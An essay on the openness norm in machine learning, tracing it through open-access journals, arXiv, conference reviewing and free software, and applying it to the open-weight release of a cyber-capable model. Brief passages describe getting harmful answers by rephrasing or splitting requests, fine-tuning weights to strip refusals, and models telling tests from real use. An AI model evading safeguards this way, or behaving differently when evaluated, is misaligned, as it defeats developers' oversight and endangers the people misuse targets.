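# Openness in machine learning: where the norm came from and how it shapes judgments of misuse risk

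## What openness and misuse risk mean, and how bias would show

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a language model much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the news report *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, for about two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Then it put them online for anyone to download.

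Machine learning builds programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Under the field's long-standing openness norm, researchers expect one another to make papers, code, data and often trained models freely available unless there is a strong reason not to. Models like GLM-5.3 challenge that norm. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for the rival developer Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they granted that defenders can use it too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* expressed less concern, citing early tests of other open models that suggested the alarm might exceed the threat.

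Either side could be right, but either could also be swayed by what it hopes is true. An engineer who has spent ten years on open software has a reason to hope that release is harmless, and a company that sells access to a closed model has a reason to hope that it isn't. Testing whether such hopes bias estimates of risk first requires some definitions.

### What can be open

The makers of a model can share or withhold four things: a paper describing the method, the code that trains or runs the model, the data it learned from (text, images or other material), and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights.

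An outsider who has only the paper knows the idea but must still train the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Weights alone give outsiders a working model, though they can't rebuild it from scratch. The weights therefore usually matter most for misuse. But Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, also rated training code and technical papers as a serious misuse concern, because people can adapt them to harmful ends.

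Most models that people call open are released with their weights and little else. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the data and training code are public. "Open source" is an older and stricter term from software, for a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute a program for any purpose. People disagree about how it should apply to AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, asks for detailed information about a model's training data but not for the complete data, according to the glossary in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). Lambert (2026), in the lecture *Open Language Models*, asks for weights, data and code together. GLM-5.3's weights are public, but its licence requires a security review from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, and Lambert does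 not count licences with such added conditions as open source.

### From closed model to full release

Solaiman described release as a gradient with six levels, and later authors have adjusted them slightly. The levels differ in how much the developer can still do once people are using the model.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
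| Fully closed | Its own staff | Everything, including keeping the model secret | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Selected partners | Organisations it has approved | Monitor use, refuse applicants, withdraw access | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hosted | People using its website or app | Monitor, filter, block users, change or retire the model | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | People whose own software sends it requests | The same, and limit the rate of requests | Claude 4 |
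| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Set licence terms, offer fixes, ask websites to remove copies | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Anyone, who can also study the data and retrain | The same as for open weights | OLMo |

Moving from an API to open weights is a large step. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, drew the dividing line there because developers of closed models can update safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns, cut off a user or shut the whole system down, but no developer can do this to a copy of an open model on someone else's machine. Staged release means widening access in steps, by model size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm.

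Some arrangements are hard to classify. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of models with public weights, code and data, but a person must accept a use policy before downloading them. This records the person's promise to follow the policy, but it doesn't let the developers see how the models are then used. Access restrictions can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and by Solaiman's account someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

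A closed model doesn't guarantee control either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and thieves could steal the weights, although no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025. The developer of a closed model has chances to intervene, but it may not notice the misuse or act on it.

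### Why nobody can take weights back

Developers can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. They can delete the original, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove their copies, which stops many casual users. But a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere or may already have one. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and 3 further-trained ones. One user can account for many downloads, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many copies to track down.

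When a hosted model has a flaw, its developer can fix it once for every user. With open weights, the developer can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it. Safeguards are also easier to remove, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own examples) until it stops refusing requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and cited research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose.

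So developers have to do most of their safety work before release. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or attack the model themselves to see what a hostile user could turn it into. Because release can't be undone, waiting also has value. A company that keeps a model closed this year can still open it next year.

The permanence of a release also has benefits, though. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observed that companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. A scientist with a copy of an open model's weights can still repeat the experiment. Someone who distrusts the companies may think the main reason to release a model is that it can't be withdrawn.

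### Misuse risk and marginal risk

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people deliberately using a model to do damage. Each possible harm is weighted by how likely and how severe it is, so a small chance of a catastrophe and a near-certainty of many small frauds both count. The term excludes accidents and anything a model might do without human direction.

A release decision depends on marginal risk, which is the change in risk that a release causes compared with what people could already do without it. Criminals wrote fraudulent emails before language models existed, so a model that writes them no better or more cheaply adds little risk. To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps: name the threat and the likely attacker, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add risk, ask how easily defences could adapt,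 and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six did not on their own establish an increased risk, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that this doesn't make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues' judgments of the marginal risk of open models differed a lot by type of harm. They judged the risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it easy for amateurs to target a specific person and defences looked weak. Both judgments were about the models of early 2024, and the first in particular may not hold for models that can build a working attack.

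The misuse risk a model adds depends on what attackers could do without it. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, against 32.2 for Kimi K3, its closest open-weight rival in overall ability, and 78.0 for Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 looks like a large advance if attackers would otherwise use Kimi K3, but not if they could use Mythos 5. Anthropic makes organisations register before they can use its most capable models for such work, so a criminal may not get access. An analyst has to decide which comparison describes the attacker's real alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

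The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a great deal. Even an accurate measure of marginal risk doesn't settle whether to release something, because it leaves out the benefits.

### Why two people disagree about a release

Two researchers who study the same model may disagree about releasing it because they value different things. Both might think there is a 1 per cent chance that the release contributes to a serious attack, but only one accepts that chance to keep a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Lambert's list of why people support open models includes commercial advantage, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom for its own sake. None of these is an estimate of danger, and no experiment on the model would refute them. Solaiman wrote that personal values around openness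 are a large factor in release decisions, which is not in itself an accusation of bias. Özcan and colleagues also make a value judgment when they argue that developers should open a model only on credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, because this puts the burden of proof on developers.

Or the two may start from different background beliefs. One may come from computer security and have watched published flaws get fixed, while the other comes from biology and has seen no comparably quick repair for a pathogen. They may also be picturing different attackers, such as a bored teenager and a state programme. Zhang found that evaluations routinely leave such assumptions unstated, and Kapoor and colleagues thought much of the disagreement over open models came from studies that analysed different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

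Two people who start with different estimates of a model's danger can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even if both interpret it correctly. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. By the rules of probability, both people should multiply their odds of danger by three. Someone who began at 1 per cent goes to about 3 per cent, and someone who began at 20 per cent goes to about 43 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to about 40.

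Bias is a fault in how a researcher handles evidence, which makes her conclusion depend on her wishes as well as on the tests. If a second result is as strong as the first but points towards harmlessness, the two cancel, and a researcher who started at 20 per cent should end at 20 per cent. She ends at about 8 per cent if she wants the release to go ahead and finds an excuse to ignore the alarming result, or at 43 per cent if she wants it stopped and ignores the reassuring one.

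The wish can come from money or from an identity commitment. An identity commitment is a belief or principle that marks membership of a group, so that giving it up brings social or personal loss. Both openness and caution can be such commitments for some people.

### Three tests for bias

**Asymmetric scrutiny** means demanding more of evidence against one's position than of evidence for it. Readers can check for it by imagining that the same study had reached the opposite result. For example, someone who dismisses a study of forty volunteers that found a model helps attackers can ask whether they would also have dismissed it if it had found no help. The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues can serve as a common standard if people apply them to reassuring papers as well as alarming ones.

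A person may reasonably want much stronger evidence before an irreversible release than before a short delay, because a mistaken release could do more harm. This rule about when to act becomes bias only when it changes their estimate of how likely harm is. Unequal standards can also be reasonable because some kinds of evidence are weaker than others. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, every reader should give a failed safety test more weight than a passed one.

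A single missed forecast says very little about bias, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Repeated misses in one direction are harder to attribute to chance. If a forecaster is as likely to guess too high as too low, five independent forecasts will all miss on the same side only one time in sixteen, and ten will do so about one time in 500. But five predictions that rest on the same assumption about attackers are closer to one prediction than to five independent ones, and an honest person with a wrong assumption will miss the same way several times. Repeated misses suggest bias when the forecaster keeps making similar forecasts despite them.

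Forecasts of misuse are also hard to check. A warning can lead to fixes that prevent the harm, which makes the forecast look wrong even though it helped. And because developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, some harm may never be counted.

Bias can show over time as **standards that change when they stop supporting the favoured conclusion**. An advocate of release might say that the fair comparison is with a search engine, then switch to closed models once a model clearly beats a search engine. An advocate of caution might ask for a safety evaluation, then call evaluations worthless once the model passes. Each new standard might be defensible by itself, and some changes reflect new evidence. For example, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which is a good reason to trust passed tests less than before. But an honest change of standard also applies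 where it weakens one's own case, so someone who has stopped trusting evaluations should also stop citing the ones that supported their view.

Writing down the standard beforehand can prevent most of this bias. Zhang proposes that developers record their assumptions about the attacker, including skills, money and time, before they run an evaluation, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Few disputes about open models have had such a record.

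Without one, an outsider sees only that two parties disagree, which doesn't meet any of these tests. Z.ai gains customers and reputation from releasing weights, and Anthropic sells access to a competing product. Those interests are a good reason to look at how each has treated evidence across many cases, but they don't show which of the two, if either, misjudged GLM-5.3.

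## How academic machine learning made free sharing the rule

The openness norm is older than either company. Most machine learning researchers got it from university science, where people get no credit for results they keep secret.

### Merton's norm and Mitroff's counter-norm

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, gave the classic account of this rule. Merton tried to infer the moral code of scientists from their habits, their writings and the things that made them indignant. One of the four norms he arrived at was "communism", by which he meant common ownership of findings. (The others were impersonal standards for judging claims, disinterestedness and organised scepticism.)

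The sociologist Robert Merton argued that every discovery belongs to the whole community because it depends on others' earlier work. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could charge anyone for using it. The discoverer gets only recognition, which is why scientists fight so bitterly over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Since nobody can recognise a finding they haven't heard of, a scientist who wants credit has to publish.

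Merton's example of a scientist who didn't share his results was Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished in eighteenth-century England. Cavendish made no money from withholding them, but people still disapproved, and Merton quotes the novelist Aldous Huxley calling such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton concluded that scientists follow their norms partly because the norms work and partly because they believe them to be right. The second reason could make openness part of a researcher's identity, since she may feel that she has done something wrong by withholding a result, even if she had a good reason.

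Merton's evidence was historical examples and quotations, so it shows more about what scientists profess than about how often they comply. Ian Mitroff's *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) reports on three and a half years of work with 42 prestigious scientists who studied the lunar rocks. Mitroff found them passionate, competitive and attached to their own theories, and proposed that each of Merton's norms has an opposite that scientists also live by. In his list, reproduced in the course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, the opposite of common ownership is "solitariness", which lets discoverers control what happens to their findings and can make secrecy a moral duty.

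Mitroff didn't think of the counter-norms as lapses. In a passage that Phil Davis quoted on a library mailing list, he wrote that science would probably collapse if any of the norms operated without restraint. His sample of 42 elite lunar scientists was narrow, and he called his list tentative, but it suggests that a scientist who holds something back isn't necessarily breaking with the traditions of science. However, the secrecy Mitroff described protects the discoverer. Neither his list nor Merton's includes holding back a result to protect the public.

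### The editors who left *Machine Learning*

The fight over openness in machine learning began with the price of a journal. Around 2000, the field's main journal was *Machine Learning*, owned by the commercial publisher Kluwer. A university paid $1,050 a year for full access and an individual paid $120. Leslie Kaelbling, a member of the editorial board, recalled in a message that the editors had demanded free electronic copies for years without success. Harnad (2001) forwarded her message to a mailing list in *Entire Editoral Board Resigns En Masse*.

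Kaelbling resigned first. According to Genome Biology (2001), she considered several ways of publishing before choosing the model of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had been free to read since 1993. She and her colleagues created the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in the spring of 2000. Its articles were free online, and authors kept the copyright.

On 8 October 2001, forty members of the old journal's board resigned together. In a letter that Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they argued that the interests of researchers and publishers had coincided in the 1980s, when papers could hardly circulate unless a publisher printed and mailed them, but that the internet had ended this. In their view, authors received none of the subscription money, and the fees now mainly separated them from a potentially much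 larger community of researchers worldwide. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The editors who stayed had a case too. Robert Holte, the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, replied in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* that a third of the board had not resigned, and that Kluwer had added so many pages that the price per page was only a penny above its 1996 level. Within days of the letter, Kluwer also began letting authors post their own papers online. Kaelbling called this reasonable and said she probably wouldn't have bothered to start a journal if it had been the policy all along.

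The new journal did well. By 2004 its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, had reached 4.317, according to *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2004). Young researchers could now make their work free to read without giving up prestige. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that early giants of the field had consciously created its openness norm, a description that fits the resignation well.

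The forty editors did not discuss misuse in their letter, and they had little reason to. They wanted to share papers about algorithms, most of which could do little by themselves in 2001, and only a publisher stood to lose. So the field settled its views on openness in a dispute where the case for restricting access was mostly about revenue.

### How the norm spread to preprints, code and reviews

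Researchers also stopped waiting for journals and peer review, and began posting their papers as preprints on arXiv, a free online archive. Lemire (2026) recalled in *Research paper overload* that physicists started it in 1991 and that mathematicians and computer scientists gradually followed. Physics Today put arXiv's collection at nearly 3 million preprints.

Before a paper appears on arXiv, volunteer moderators check that it is original research of scholarly interest and in the right category, but they don't referee it. arXiv's published examples of reasons for declining a paper include plagiarism, poor preparation and offensive images, but not potential for misuse. Once posted, a paper joins the permanent record, and arXiv considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to submit it. Publication on arXiv is therefore about as hard to reverse as a release of model weights,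 and it usually happens before any peer reviewer has read the paper.

Sharing code took longer to become the norm. In 2007 Sören Sonnenburg and fifteen colleagues published *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* in the new free journal. They complained that researchers described powerful methods in papers but rarely shared working implementations, so other people had to rebuild the methods from the text, and the resulting programs were hard to use and combine. They attributed this to how little credit researchers got for software. They proposed that journals review programs and publish short articles about them, so that programmers could earn citations as theorists did. The journal set up a section for this. Sonnenburg and his colleagues borrowed their idea of a proper licence from the free software movement, but they relied on academic credit to encourage sharing.

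The big conferences, which matter more than journals in this field, also pressed researchers to share their work. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the three largest, began asking for code with accepted papers. In 2021 it had every author fill in a checklist that covered reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes. Authors could answer "no" to the question about code, and reviewers weren't supposed to reject a paper for that alone unless the code was central to its contribution. NeurIPS also had ethics reviewers look at papers that raised concerns. The checklist made authors consider both openness and harm, but it didn't settle what to do when the two conflicted.

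A third large conference series, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), has reviewed papers in public since 2013. It uses a website called OpenReview, where anyone can read the submitted papers and the anonymous reviews and add comments. Papers become public at submission and stay public even if rejected, so by the time a reviewer can raise a concern about a paper, its author can no longer withhold it. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors decide whether to publish those of rejected papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) kept its reviewing private until 2025.

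### The 2018 boycott

By 2018 free access was so normal in machine learning that many researchers objected to a new subscription journal. Springer Nature had announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which would charge its readers. On a Saturday at the end of April, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of the forty who had resigned in 2001, posted a petition whose signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. The petition had 2,160 signatories by Tuesday morning, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), and about 3,000 by 15 May, according to a *Science* report excerpted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).

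The petition objected both to subscriptions and to the author fees that keep many open-access journals free to read. Its text, which Boing Boing's *Thousands of prominent AI researchers tell Nature they won't have anything to* (2018) reprinted, noted that almost all the main machine learning outlets charged neither readers nor authors. Dietterich argued that both kinds of fee shut out students and staff at poorer universities, and that science moves faster when anyone can read and contribute.

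The publisher replied that selective journals cost money to run, and that spreading the cost among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. The argument was reasonable, since free journals also have to pay for servers and staff, but it didn't persuade the signatories. The journal launched anyway in January 2019.

The petition's signatures show how easy it had become to defend openness in public, and how many well-known people would do it within three days, though we can't tell from them what the people who didn't sign thought or how many signed because a supervisor had. Hutson (2018), in *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion*, traced this spirit of openness to the hacker culture from which computer science grew.

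### What a researcher loses by withholding

Nobody has to punish a machine learning researcher for keeping work private. The ordinary way of earning credit does it automatically.

Free sharing starts with researchers' need to show that they had an idea first. A conference takes months to review a paper, and in a crowded field another group may well have the same idea in the meantime. A preprint carries a public date, so researchers can establish priority by posting one immediately.

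Researchers also have a reason to release their code. If others can download and run it in an afternoon, some will build on the method and cite the paper, and others will use it as the baseline that their own method has to beat. Without the code, they would have to rebuild the method from its description, and many would choose a rival method with working code instead.

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods publicly. A benchmark is a shared task with shared data and an agreed way of scoring, so two groups that have never met can find out whose method does better. A group that won't use the common test has to ask people to take its word for its results. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered its annual competition and had an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent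 for the next best entry. Other researchers didn't need to know or trust them to accept the result, and most of the field took up their approach within a few years.

Suppose a doctoral student builds a method for cloning voices and holds it back for six months while she works on a way to detect the clones. In the third month, another group posts the same idea with code. That group gets the credit, and later researchers cite its work and compare their methods with its program. When her own paper comes out, it looks like a late copy. Her delay also protects hardly anyone, because the method is public after three months anyway. Waiting sets back her career, and any benefit would have gone to strangers who would never know about it.

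This student has a strong reason to hope that cloned voices are harmless. If she concludes that they are, she can publish at once with a clear conscience and stay on good terms with her colleagues. This gives her a motive for bias, though she might reach the same conclusion by looking at the evidence carefully.

These losses are hard to measure. Even if papers with public code get more citations, the reason may be that strong groups are more likely to share and people cite their papers for the ideas. The loss also depends on what a researcher withholds. Someone who publishes a paper but withholds the weights still gets priority and most of the recognition, and would get neither by withholding the paper. Academics can therefore withhold a trained model and lose less than the norm might suggest, at least if reviewers accept results that they can't reproduce.

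### Why companies let their researchers publish

Companies gain less than academics do from the recognition Merton described, and they have trade secrets to protect. But from about 2013, large technology firms let their AI researchers publish freely, mostly because they couldn't otherwise hire the people they wanted.

The economist Scott Stern measured how much scientists value the right to publish in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing salaries at firms that allow publication with salaries at firms that don't can be misleading, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom. For example, a star candidate might have two offers, one for $90,000 with the right to publish and one for $110,000 without it, while a weaker candidate has a single offer of $70,000 without it. The average offer is $90,000 with or without the right to publish, so the right seems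 to cost nothing, even though the star would have to give up $20,000 to get it.

Stern got around this by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and comparing the offers each person received. He found that jobs that let people take part in science paid less. In the 1999 working paper, he estimated that firms that allowed publication paid about 25 per cent less on average. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person, as the example suggests it would.

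The 25 per cent figure comes from biologists in the 1990s and can't be assumed to hold for AI engineers in 2026. It also doesn't explain why people accept lower pay in return for the right to publish. Some may love science, and others may want a public record of their work to help them get their next job. Either way, an employer can offer the right to publish in place of some salary, or use it to win a candidate whom a secretive rival also wants.

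Yann LeCun agreed to set up Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 on the condition that it do its research in the open, and the lab went on to publish its papers and much of its code. Apple, by contrast, had a reputation for secrecy, which reporters blamed for its difficulties in hiring AI researchers. In December 2016 its new director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced at the NeurIPS conference that Apple would let its researchers publish. Apple released its first such paper that month.

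The difference was still visible in 2018, when employees of Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM signed the boycott petition but, as the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP noticed, nobody from Apple had. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, signed and publicly praised the field's record on open access.

Dean was defending access to published research, however, and Google could support that while keeping its search engine and advertising systems secret. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report complained that some signatories on leave at Amazon or Google were indignant about subscription fees but not bothered that their own work was becoming corporate property. The complaint is harsh, but companies did adopt the norm only as far as they needed to in order to hire. That usually meant sharing papers, often code and sometimes trained models. Several later cut back on what they let people publish.

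### Where support for openness runs out

The survey in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of ordinary researchers' views than any petition can. The organisers of ICLR 2025 sent it to everyone involved in the conference and got 4,102 responses, of which 2,385 were complete. About 40 per cent of the respondents were doctoral students and about a quarter were professors.

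More than 80 per cent of respondents supported releasing the reviews of accepted papers, and a similar share wanted the public to be able to comment on those papers. But only 27.1 per cent would release all rejected manuscripts. The main reason was fear that new reviewers might hold a paper's earlier rejection against it if that rejection were public, which the researchers call resubmission bias. Respondents were asked to rank five possible effects of full openness, and 41 per cent ranked this one as the most important. About 30 per cent said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences.

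The questionnaire went only to people who had taken part in a conference that publishes everything, which probably raises the figures, although Rao and colleagues consider their respondents broadly representative of the field. Support for open reviewing has also declined since 2013, when a similar survey followed ICLR's first year on OpenReview. The share who thought open reviewing made decisions fairer fell from about 75 per cent to 55 per cent, and the share who had found that public comments helped them improve a paper fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent.

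The survey covered opinions about reviews and manuscripts, so it can't stand in for researchers' views on sharing trained models. Someone who wants rejected papers kept private may be happy to see a powerful model's weights online, and the reverse is just as possible. The survey does show that most of these researchers weigh openness against other things. Large majorities support it until it threatens their own next submission. They may find it easier to overlook harm to victims of misuse, who are strangers to them, but the survey didn't cover this.

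In 2026 arXiv itself came under strain. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools had made papers much quicker to write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that the September 2026 papers alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets. It announced that from 1 October each person may submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv works out better rules and tools.

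The cap followed several smaller restrictions, which Gault (2026) listed for the news site 404 Media. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it introduced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. Dietterich, now the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, explained the October cap to reporters. He said a fairly small group of authors was submitting many poor papers and using up the moderators' time, so good papers waited days or weeks. Although he had quit one journal over its prices and led a boycott of another, he evidently didn't think free access obliged arXiv to accept everything.

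The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv was now setting the pace of science by how many hours its volunteers could spare. She accepted that the moderators were overwhelmed, and noted that submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. But she argued that a researcher with good AI tools can get from one question to the next in days, and that under the new rule even rejected papers count towards the limit of two.

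Dietterich and Avasthi disagree about the volume and quality of submissions. The cap applies regardless of a paper's risk, so a researcher with three harmless papers has to hold one back until the next month, while a researcher with one dangerous paper can submit it immediately. The cap also didn't reduce total submissions at first. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the rule, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

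## What machine learning took from the free software movement

Machine learning researchers got the practice of publishing papers from university science. Their ideas about what strangers may do with a copy of a program came mostly from the free software movement, which a programmer at an AI laboratory started in the 1980s.

### How free software began

Richard Stallman joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971 to work on an operating system that its staff had written. He recalled in *The GNU Project* that anyone who saw an unfamiliar program running there could ask for its source code and reuse parts of it. The lab also gladly let people from other universities and companies use its programs.

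This ended in the early 1980s. A company called Symbolics hired away nearly all of the lab's programmers in 1981, and when the lab bought a new computer the next year, its administrators chose the manufacturer's operating system over the lab's own. Users of the commercial systems of the time had to sign a nondisclosure agreement just to get a copy that would run. Stallman saw signing as a promise not to help your neighbour. He was already angry that someone had refused to give the lab the source code for its printer's control program, which lacked features he wanted.

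Stallman thought such terms were wrong however good the software was, because they divided people and left users helpless. In January 1984 he quit his job so that MIT couldn't claim his work, and began writing a free operating system called GNU. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users have four freedoms:

- **Freedom 0:** to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
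- **Freedom 1:** to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- **Freedom 2:** to redistribute copies.
- **Freedom 3:** to distribute their own modified versions, which also requires the source code.

The numbering starts at zero because the movement listed only three freedoms until about 1990, then decided that running the program was more basic than the others and put it first. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. Stallman sold an early GNU program on tape for $150.

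Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation use a program for any kind of job without having to tell the developer what they are doing. A model behind an API can't meet this condition, since the developer can watch the requests and refuse them. The four freedoms must also be irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the licence, so a program that its developer could take back wouldn't be free. People who worry about misuse, however, see it as a danger that nobody can take back released weights.

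### Why Freedom 0 covers harmful uses

Stallman argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that even a licence condition against using a program for torture wouldn't work. Licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that tortures people will ignore the licence or get the lawsuit dismissed. Where the state does punish a harmful act, such as fraud, the law already applies to people who use free software, so a licence condition adds nothing.

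Stallman expects that even if courts enforced such conditions, people would write far too many of them. He supports medical experiments on animals and isn't a pacifist, so he would reject an animal rights group's licence and a ban on military use, while other programmers would insist on both. An operating system has hundreds of components by different authors. Before each task, a user would have to check whether any of them forbade it, and Stallman thinks most users would give up and switch to proprietary software.

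He also thinks that developers have no right to this power. If someone sold pens with conditions on what buyers could write, he argues, we shouldn't stand for it, even though people use pens to write horrible things, such as orders to torture a dissident.

None of these arguments includes the claim that harm is rare. A person can expect a program to do a great deal of damage and still support Freedom 0, holding that the program's licence shouldn't restrict its use. That position is easier to accept, though, for someone who thinks the risk of misuse is low.

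The arguments also suit some software better than others. The argument about clashing licence conditions is strong for an operating system with hundreds of parts, but weaker for a language model, which is a single large object that usually comes under one licence. The pen analogy works because a pen adds almost nothing to a torturer's power, but a model that can write a working cyberattack may add a lot to an attacker's. Comparing such a model to a pen assumes that its marginal risk is small, which is the question the analogy was meant to settle.

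Free software principles leave developers room for caution. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* holds that a developer who keeps a program private misses a chance to do good but wrongs nobody. Stallman adds that developers can influence how people use their software by choosing which functions to write. By these rules, a company may keep a dangerous model to itself or leave virology out of its training data, but if it distributes the model, it may not forbid particular uses. In academic science, by contrast, a researcher who withholds work loses credit, whatever her reasons.

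Free software principles also permit safety training. The GNU Project says a program that rejects certain inputs doesn't violate Freedom 0, because users are free to remove the part that rejects them. By the same reasoning, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads it may train the refusals away.

### From the GPL to "open source"

A program that starts out free may not stay free. MIT released the X Window System, software for displaying windows on a screen, under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, including closed versions. Computer companies adapted it and shipped it under nondisclosure agreements, so most people who used X had none of the freedoms MIT had granted.

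Stallman's remedy was "copyleft", which he put into practice in the GNU General Public License (GPL). The author keeps the copyright and uses it to let anyone run, copy and change the program, on the condition that whoever distributes it, or a larger program that incorporates it, passes on the same freedoms without adding restrictions. A company that improves a GPL program and sells the result must therefore offer its customers the source code.

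By the late 1990s some supporters of free software thought its moral language was putting businesses off. On 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser, a small group met in Palo Alto to plan how to use the attention the announcement had drawn. They wanted a label that would separate the method from the philosophy, according to the Open Source Initiative (2006), the organisation that grew out of the meeting. An early version of its account, *History of the Open Source effort*, stated more bluntly that they wanted to drop the "confrontational attitude" of free software. The name "open source" came from Christine Peterson, who ran a think tank and, according to Peterson's *How I coined the term 'open source'*, wasn't a software developer.

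Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, adapted its definition of open source from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system. The definition's sixth clause has the same rule about use as Freedom 0. A licence may not keep anyone from using the program in a particular "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. But the reason for the rule is different, since *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), published by the Initiative, explains that the clause is mainly meant to stop licences from shutting out commercial users.

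In *The Open Source Definition*, Perens (1999) defended the clause with harder cases. He wrote that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must be equally able to use a program, because the argument over abortion belongs in Congress. For another clause, which forbids discrimination against groups of people, his example was a University of California licence that barred the South African police from using a program for designing electronics. He thought the aim was laudable under apartheid, but the ban remained after apartheid ended, and people who built on the program had to keep it in their own licences.

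Stallman never accepted the name "open source". He agreed that it covers roughly the same programs as "free software", but complained that it appealed to executives by leaving out freedom and principle. From 1998 on, a person could therefore support the same licences for moral or commercial reasons, so it is hard to tell from someone's choice of licence whether it reflects a commitment central to their identity.

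### How programmers made the principles their own

Debian offers the clearest evidence that a commitment to openness can be a condition of membership. In 1999 its leader proposed criteria for selecting new members, and the first was a strong opinion in favour of free software, which he deliberately listed twice. The admission procedure that followed took months and sometimes a year, according to *Coding Freedom* (2013) by the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who studied the project from 2000 to 2005. Before taking the technical tests, applicants met an existing member to prove who they were, answered questions about the project's principles, and wrote about how they had come to free software.

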